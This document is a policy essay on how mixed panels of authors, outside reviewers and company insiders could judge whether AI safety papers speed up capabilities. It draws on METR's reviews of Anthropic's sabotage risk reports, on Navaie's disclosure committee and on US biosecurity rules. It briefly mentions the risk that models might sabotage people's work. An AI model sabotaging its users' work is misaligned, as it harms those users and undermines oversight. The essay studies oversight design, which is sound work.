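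Hyena is evidence against Hendrycks's impression that capabilities researchers weren't learning anything useful from interpretability, since one group said publicly that it had. It doesn't refute his statement about leading models. Accuracy was also a narrow test, because Hendrycks's own list of general capabilities includes efficiency and scalability, which Hyena was designed to improve. If a leading developer had adopted Hyena and saved a fifth of its training compute, that would have been a side effect by his definition, even with no change in accuracy.

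Now suppose a judge in 2022 had given a 30% chance that a certain interpretability paper would have a side effect on capabilities, and that Hyena's designers later relied on that paper. The judge's score depends on what "side effect" meant:

| Sign agreed beforehand | Did it happen? | Score for a 30% prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A capabilities paper cites the work | Yes | 0.49 |
| A capabilities team credits the work with helping its design | Yes | 0.49 |
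| The resulting design saves at least 10% of compute in a published test | Yes | 0.49 |
| A leading general-purpose language model is known to use the design | No | 0.09 |

If nobody had fixed the sign in advance, the judge could now choose the last row and a critic could choose any of the others.

Citations are the easiest sign to check. Mahajan, Yilin and yix (2025), in *TastyBench*, go further and use citation velocity as a rough measure of how much a paper accelerated its field. If $C$ is a paper's total number of citations at time $t$, its velocity is

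$$V(t) = \frac{dC}{dt}.$$

Some researchers estimate a paper's citation velocity by fitting a straight line to its citation counts over fixed periods. They like the measure because it favours efficiency improvements that many other researchers can use. But for a safety paper, a high velocity may only mean that other safety researchers are building on it, as its authors wanted. Someone judging whether the paper advanced capabilities would have to count citations from capabilities papers separately, and even then many would be background references that didn't affect the citing work.

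An acknowledgement like the Hyena team's is better evidence, because the researchers who used the work are describing how it helped. But "wouldn't have been possible" may be politeness, so acknowledgements will overstate the effect of some papers. They will also miss other papers completely, because a company that takes an idea from an interpretability paper and never publishes the result gives no credit.

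Adoption is the closest measure of what the judge cares about, because a design affects the most capable models only if somebody trains them with it. But adoption is slow and depends on more than a design's quality. Developers have spent years adapting their chips and software to Transformers, so even a better design might not spread. Frontier developers also keep many details of their models secret, so an idea could be in use without anyone announcing it.

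For most papers, a measured gain is the best sign to agree on, because anyone with the code and enough computing power can check it within months, without relying on the authors' politeness or a company's openness. When a paper might change how developers design or train models, judges should also predict whether developers will adopt it, and name in advance the developers who will be asked whether they used it. If those developers refuse to answer, the judge should record the prediction as unresolved, since counting silence as "no" would reward judges for clearing papers that companies use in secret.

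## How to combine judges

A mixed panel combines judges who have inside knowledge with judges who have no stake in the verdict. But a badly run panel can be less reliable than its best member working alone.

### Three judges and 100 papers

Suppose an author, an outside reviewer and a company insider all judge the same 100 safety papers, 10 of which have a material side effect on capabilities. Their accuracy, with invented numbers, is as follows:

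| Judge | Side effects caught | Harmless papers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Author | 30% | 5% |
| Outside reviewer | 50% | 20% |
| Insider | 80% | 10% |

Suppose also that they make their mistakes independently, and that the panel flags a paper if any one of them does. The chance that all three miss a side effect is

$$0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.07,$$

so on average the panel misses 0.7 of the 10 side effects and catches 9.3. The chance that all three clear a harmless paper is

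$$0.95 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.684,$$

so the panel clears about 61.6 of the 90 harmless papers and flags the other 28.4. If all three clear a paper, the chance that it has a side effect is

$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + 61.6} \approx 1.1\%,$$

down from 10% before anyone read it.

Now suppose the insider reads the author's verdict first and copies it. The form still has three signatures, but only two people have judged the paper. They miss $0.7 \times 0.5 = 35\%$ of the side effects, or 3.5 papers, and clear $0.95 \times 0.8 = 76\%$ of the harmless papers, or 68.4. The chance that a cleared paper has a side effect is now

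$$\frac{3.5}{3.5 + 68.4} \approx 4.9\%.$$

The insider working alone would have done better. They would have missed 2 side effects and cleared 81 harmless papers, so a paper they cleared would have a 2.4% chance of having a side effect. If the insider copies the author on even a quarter of the papers, the panel misses 1.4 side effects instead of 0.7.

The decision rule matters as well:

| Rule | Side effects caught (of 10) | Harmless papers flagged (of 90) | Chance that a cleared paper has a side effect |
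|---|---|---|---|
| Any one flag, independent judges | 9.3 | 28.4 | 1.1% |
| Insider alone | 8.0 | 9.0 | 2.4% |
| At least two flags, independent judges | 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.9% |
| Any one flag, insider copies author | 6.5 | 21.6 | 4.9% |

A majority vote catches fewer side effects here than the insider alone, because the two weaker judges often outvote the strongest. Acting on any single flag catches nearly all of them, but only about a quarter of the flagged papers have a side effect. A single flag should therefore lead to a closer look at the paper, not an immediate block.

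Judges who have never met can still make the same mistakes if they rely on the same evidence. For example, if a method improves only very large models and no judge has tested it on one, they will probably all conclude that it doesn't advance capabilities. Adding a judge who can examine different evidence therefore helps more than adding another who will read the same results table.

### Setting up a mixed panel

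1. Appoint the members before there is a paper to argue about. A convener, who runs the panel but has no vote, picks at least one outside expert with no stake in the verdict and at least one insider. The author contributes a self-assessment. If the paper comes from a developer, the insider can be a colleague of the author, provided that neither manages the other. If it comes from a university, showing the draft to a developer's employee would hand the method to that developer. A former employee now at a government institute is a safer choice, though their knowledge may be out of date.

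2. Agree in writing on what each member can see and what they may say afterwards. The outside expert needs the draft, the code and the results that the authors left out. The insider needs permission to look up the company's past attempts and, ideally, to test the method alongside its current training recipe.

3. Collect the verdicts separately. Each member estimates the gain in the tested models, the likely gain in the largest ones, and how soon developers would have had the method anyway. They then give a probability that the side effect is material. Everyone should see the author's test results, but nobody should see the author's verdict until they have sent the convener their own.

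4. Hold the discussion, and keep both the original and the revised verdicts. Safety researchers agreed more often after discussing the *TASTE* proposals, but some might have deferred to a confident colleague. A panel can check for this only if it still has the original verdicts.

5. Apply a decision rule chosen in advance. For example, any one flag could trigger a test on a larger model, after which the members with no stake in the verdict decide. The author and the insider would give evidence but not vote. The rule should also cover what happens if the voting members disagree or miss their deadline.

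6. Publish whatever reasons can be published without spreading the method. If the panel holds a paper back, it can wait until the paper's release to explain why.

7. Let the author, or anyone else affected, appeal to different people.

Combining judges works only if somebody has to act on their verdict. A company can promise to follow it, and a funder can make it a condition of the grant, as Stanford's Ethics and Society Review does by holding back the money. The insider also needs protection, because flagging a colleague's paper may annoy their manager. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a paper on military uses of AI, proposes giving institutions a veto over the transfer and use of research, with triggers set in advance, collective decisions, appeals and protection from retaliation. The proposal deliberately leaves publication out of the veto, but a panel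 could use the same safeguards.

The convener can check for copying by sending a random sample of the cleared papers to a second panel. If that panel finds many more side effects than expected, the first panel has probably been clearing papers too easily.

### Navaie's committee

In July 2026, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed rules for a similar committee in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. It would decide whether researchers may withhold material, such as code or data, because releasing it would be dangerous. The lead researcher would sit on it with an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert, or the company's own safety team if the knowledge is proprietary.

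A company must still include a named external reviewer when judging any claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. Claims used to justify releasing a model need review by a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that review experiments on people.

For each restriction, the members complete and sign a form with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how and on what scale
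- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the danger
- which level of release applies: public, public with redactions, vetted outsiders only, or delayed
- when, or under what condition, the committee will reconsider.

A public log then lists the level of release, the reconsideration date, the kinds of material withheld and the names of the members who signed. Anyone can challenge the restriction, the committee's independence or the restriction's continuation past its reconsideration date. The challenge goes to a new committee, and at least half of its members took no part in the original decision.

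Navaie designed this process to stop researchers from hiding too much. Someone judging side effects also has to worry about researchers disclosing too much, since an author usually wants the paper released. The form would need to include questions about which developers could use the method to build stronger models, and how much sooner. The lead researcher's seat on the committee would also be a problem, because they would be voting on their own paper.

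The default also needs to change, because under Navaie's rules a missing answer is a reason to refuse the restriction, so an author who wanted the paper out could benefit from an incomplete form. A panel on side effects could instead hold the paper until the form is complete or a fixed deadline passes. A log entry showing that a team has withheld its training code may interest competitors, so the convener could publish such entries in batches every few months, after some of the papers have come out.

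Navaie has not yet tested the committee, but has some evidence that outside checks are rare. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. With so few papers in the sample, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

Anthropic has combined inside and outside reviewers, although they were judging its models' risks and not the side effects of a paper. An internal team and METR each reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covers the danger that the company's models might sabotage people's work. Both had access to evidence beyond the report. Anthropic published it with both reviews, without waiting for everyone to agree.

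METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what its staff could see and what they could pass on:

| Material | What METR saw | What METR or Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|
| The risk report | The full text and the planned redactions | The redacted text, with each cut marked |
| Anthropic's answers to a checklist of assumptions | All the answers | Only the questions |
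| Estimates of the growth in computing power between models | The estimates and some of the method, which METR couldn't verify directly | A statement that Anthropic had shared an estimate |
| Employees' knowledge | One interview by the time of publication | METR's statement that it noticed no substantial inconsistencies |

The interview was meant to test the checklist. METR asked to question employees who hadn't seen their employer's answers and so couldn't repeat them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact the volunteers and other staff privately. A single interview is a weak check, but the method would suit a panel on side effects. If a company says it already uses a paper's method, an outsider could ask two engineers separately when the company started using it.

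Follow-up questions also helped, because a first answer can be wrong without anyone being dishonest. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on how its models wrote out their reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed its text before publication but made no changes. METR also publicly assessed the redactions, considering whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the company's interests justified the loss of transparency, and whether anything redacted affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions reasonable on balance. This told readers that, as far as METR could tell, the redactions weren't hiding an unfavourable result.

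In the three-judge example, Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal team's review soon after METR began. That probably saved time and pointed METR to useful evidence, but it also made it harder to know how independent the two reviews were. A convener could have withheld the draft until METR had recorded its first opinion.

The reviewers and the company also revised their documents together. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems, which is a good reason to list fewer. But readers of the final review can't easily tell which objections METR dropped because of a correction and which it dropped because of a private argument.

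METR later made it easier to see how its reviews had changed. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR marks issues that it dropped or downgraded after private correspondence, though it often can't reveal what changed its mind. In May 2026, METR published both its original review of another Anthropic report and an updated review, with an appendix on the differences.

Anthropic's power over publication has also changed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that the company could have vetoed the review entirely, though it removed nothing. The reviewers had seen only the internal report. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026),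 the team had six members and Anthropic couldn't veto their findings.

Anthropic could still redact material, as it did heavily in November. But METR had kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A panel should insist on the same right, because otherwise readers can't tell a verdict based on secret evidence from one based on very little evidence.

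### Dual-use biology in the United States

American biologists have had more time than AI researchers to work out who should judge risky research. By 2011, two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets.

A government advisory board examined the work only after the teams had made the viruses and sent their papers to journals, so it could advise only on what to publish. In December 2011 it recommended leaving out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers and new information, it supported publishing both papers in full, unanimously for one and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

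The government then moved the judgement earlier and divided it among three parties. Under rules that took effect for institutions in 2015:

| Who | Main duty |
|---|---|
| Researcher | Recognise that a project may fall under the rules and refer it to the institution |
| Institution | Have a committee of at least five people assess the project and, if it is risky, draft a plan to reduce the danger within 90 days |
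| Funder | Approve the plan and set conditions on the money |

Committee members who worked on a project or had a direct financial interest in it had to step aside, except to provide information the committee requested. A panel judging whether safety papers advance capabilities could treat company insiders the same way. For experiments likely to create especially dangerous pandemic pathogens, a 2017 policy added a review by the US Department of Health and Human Services before the department funded them.

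The system depends on researchers and institutions referring the right projects. The institutional rules were fairly easy to apply because they covered seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents and toxins, but the list contained no coronavirus. The broader test in the 2017 policy was whether a researcher could reasonably anticipate creating a dangerous pathogen. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the department for not explaining what that test meant. The department had reviewed only a handful of projects by then.

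Review rules that depend on who funds the work can leave another gap. In 2022, researchers at Boston University combined parts of two coronavirus strains with the approval of the university's safety committee. An official at the NIH institute that funded some of the team's work complained that nobody had told the agency about the experiment. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and had no duty to report it. The same could happen with an AI safety researcher who has several funders, so a panel's rules should apply to a paper regardless of who paid for the work.

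In May 2024 the White House published a policy that combined the separate rules and covered many more pathogens. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and paused federal funding for the most dangerous experiments. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. Someone designing an AI panel in 2026 can still learn from how the 2024 policy divided duties, but the policy is not a reliable guide to the rules biologists must now follow.

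AI research would be harder to sort with a list than biology research, because biologists know which virus they are studying, while a safety team may discover only at the end of a project that its method saves compute. The duty to refer a paper should therefore depend on the team's findings as well as its plans. For example, a team could be required to refer a paper if a general test score rises by more than an agreed amount.

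### Leaks, cost and delay

Every extra judge is another person who could reveal an unpublished method. METR (2026) reports that it limits this risk by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality, giving unreleased models animal codenames and letting only the researchers on a project see the models' outputs. It also logs slips and near misses.

Some of the slips METR warns its staff about would be easy to make on a panel. A calendar entry can reveal a project's name on a screen outside a meeting room. People who confirm that they don't have access to something can reveal what they do have access to. METR also warns staff against forecasting on public prediction markets on subjects they may have inside knowledge of. So if panel members write down forecasts to build a track record, the convener should keep them private until the paper is out.

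Even careful organisations attract attackers. METR's *Updates* mention two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the second, attackers probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case.

Deep access also takes a lot of staff time. Bot Mutiny reports that METR held about fifteen interviews during its eleven weeks at Anthropic and used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours. METR was studying the whole company's research, so a panel wouldn't need to repeat all of that work for every paper.

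In the invented example, acting on any one flag would send about 38 of the 100 papers for a closer look. The proposed NeurIPS panel is estimated to need 40 to 60 hours per paper, so this would take roughly 1,500 to 2,300 hours. Requiring two flags would cut the number of papers to between eight and nine and the time to 340 to 510 hours, but the panel would miss 4.5 side effects instead of 0.7.

Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute important claims. For a programme the size of Open Philanthropy's $40 million call, this would be $2–4 million, some of which could pay for panels. Funders may have to lead, because a company that accepts outside review when its competitors don't puts itself at a disadvantage.

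METR's 2025 review took ten weeks from the first shared draft to publication. If the panel took that long with each of the 28 harmless papers it flagged, it would delay useful safety research by a combined 280 weeks. The panel can release many of these papers early after a quick test of the method. For the rest, it needs a deadline and should be willing to decide despite disagreement and record the dissent, as Anthropic published its report before the reviewers had settled every disagreement.

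### Reviewers who depend on access

An outside reviewer can become less independent without taking any money. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic for its 2026 assessment, though it used free access to the company's models, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate. But an evaluator also depends on companies for future invitations. Its staff may have built their careers on knowledge that only a few companies can provide, and a company may not invite them back after a harsh verdict.

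METR's record doesn't suggest that this has stopped it from criticizing AI companies. In May 2026, METR said publicly that one of Anthropic's risk reports didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on that report alone. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access.

But in that review, in the two sabotage reviews and again in November, METR ended up agreeing that the risk was low. Anthropic may have been right each time, since METR had its own evidence, including tests of the models. An outsider can't tell from the agreement alone whether Anthropic was right.

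Access can also limit what a reviewer says elsewhere. METR tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on developers, and to avoid sweeping statements about what no developer can do. These rules are sensible protection against leaks, but they keep the people best informed about a company from discussing it freely in public. A panel should have at least one member who has signed no confidentiality agreement and sees only what the public will see. That member can report whether the published reasons are convincing on their own.

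Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of outside groups "verifying" and "auditing" companies is premature, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI. Cotra would rather make the evidence public than rely on judgement nobody else can examine. Judges of a safety paper's effect on capabilities have the same difficulty, because they have no agreed threshold. A panel could meet part of Cotra's objection by publishing its capability tests and scores with the paper. It couldn't publish a developer's secret training recipe, so readers would still have to take at least one of its answers on trust.

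To reduce a company's influence over its reviewers, the convener should choose them and the company should guarantee them access for a fixed term. Replacing some reviewers each year would also help, although new ones need time to learn how the company works.

### When rival companies confer

Each developer can answer only for itself, so a panel could include insiders from several developers, but this could create problems under US antitrust law. The law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and exchanging commercially sensitive information can itself be illegal. If employees of two developers met and agreed to delay a cheaper training method, a court might see competitors deciding together what customers can buy.

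Companies already have a reason to worry. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The minutes of a joint panel would be much stronger evidence of an agreement than public statements are.

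Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, later asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

A panel can avoid the riskiest meetings by keeping insiders from different developers apart. The convener would ask each developer separately whether it already has the method, and combine the answers without naming anyone. Insiders would supply facts, the independent members would make a recommendation, and the paper's authors would decide whether to follow it. No developer would learn another's answer or agree to do anything.

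Even a combined answer can reveal too much. If the panel asks three developers and reports that two have the method, each of those two learns that exactly one of its rivals has it. US regulators once had guidance for this problem in health care. They generally tolerated surveys of competitors' prices and wages if a third party ran them, the data was over three months old, and at least five providers contributed, with none supplying more than a quarter of any figure. They withdrew that guidance in 2023, and there are so few frontier developers that a panel would have struggled to meet it anyway. The panel could instead report only whether the paper would give at least one developer a material advantage, which is closer to what the judge needs to know.

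The evaluator METR has sent staff into both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it can't simply compare the two companies' secrets for a panel, because its confidentiality rules restrict information about a developer's unreleased models to the people on that project. Both companies would have to consent to a narrow question, such as whether their methods overlap with the one in the paper.

The organisers could also describe the panel to the US Department of Justice and ask whether the department would object. It answers such requests by stating its current enforcement intentions in a business review letter. But a favourable letter wouldn't stop customers from suing, as the chatbot subscribers did in September.
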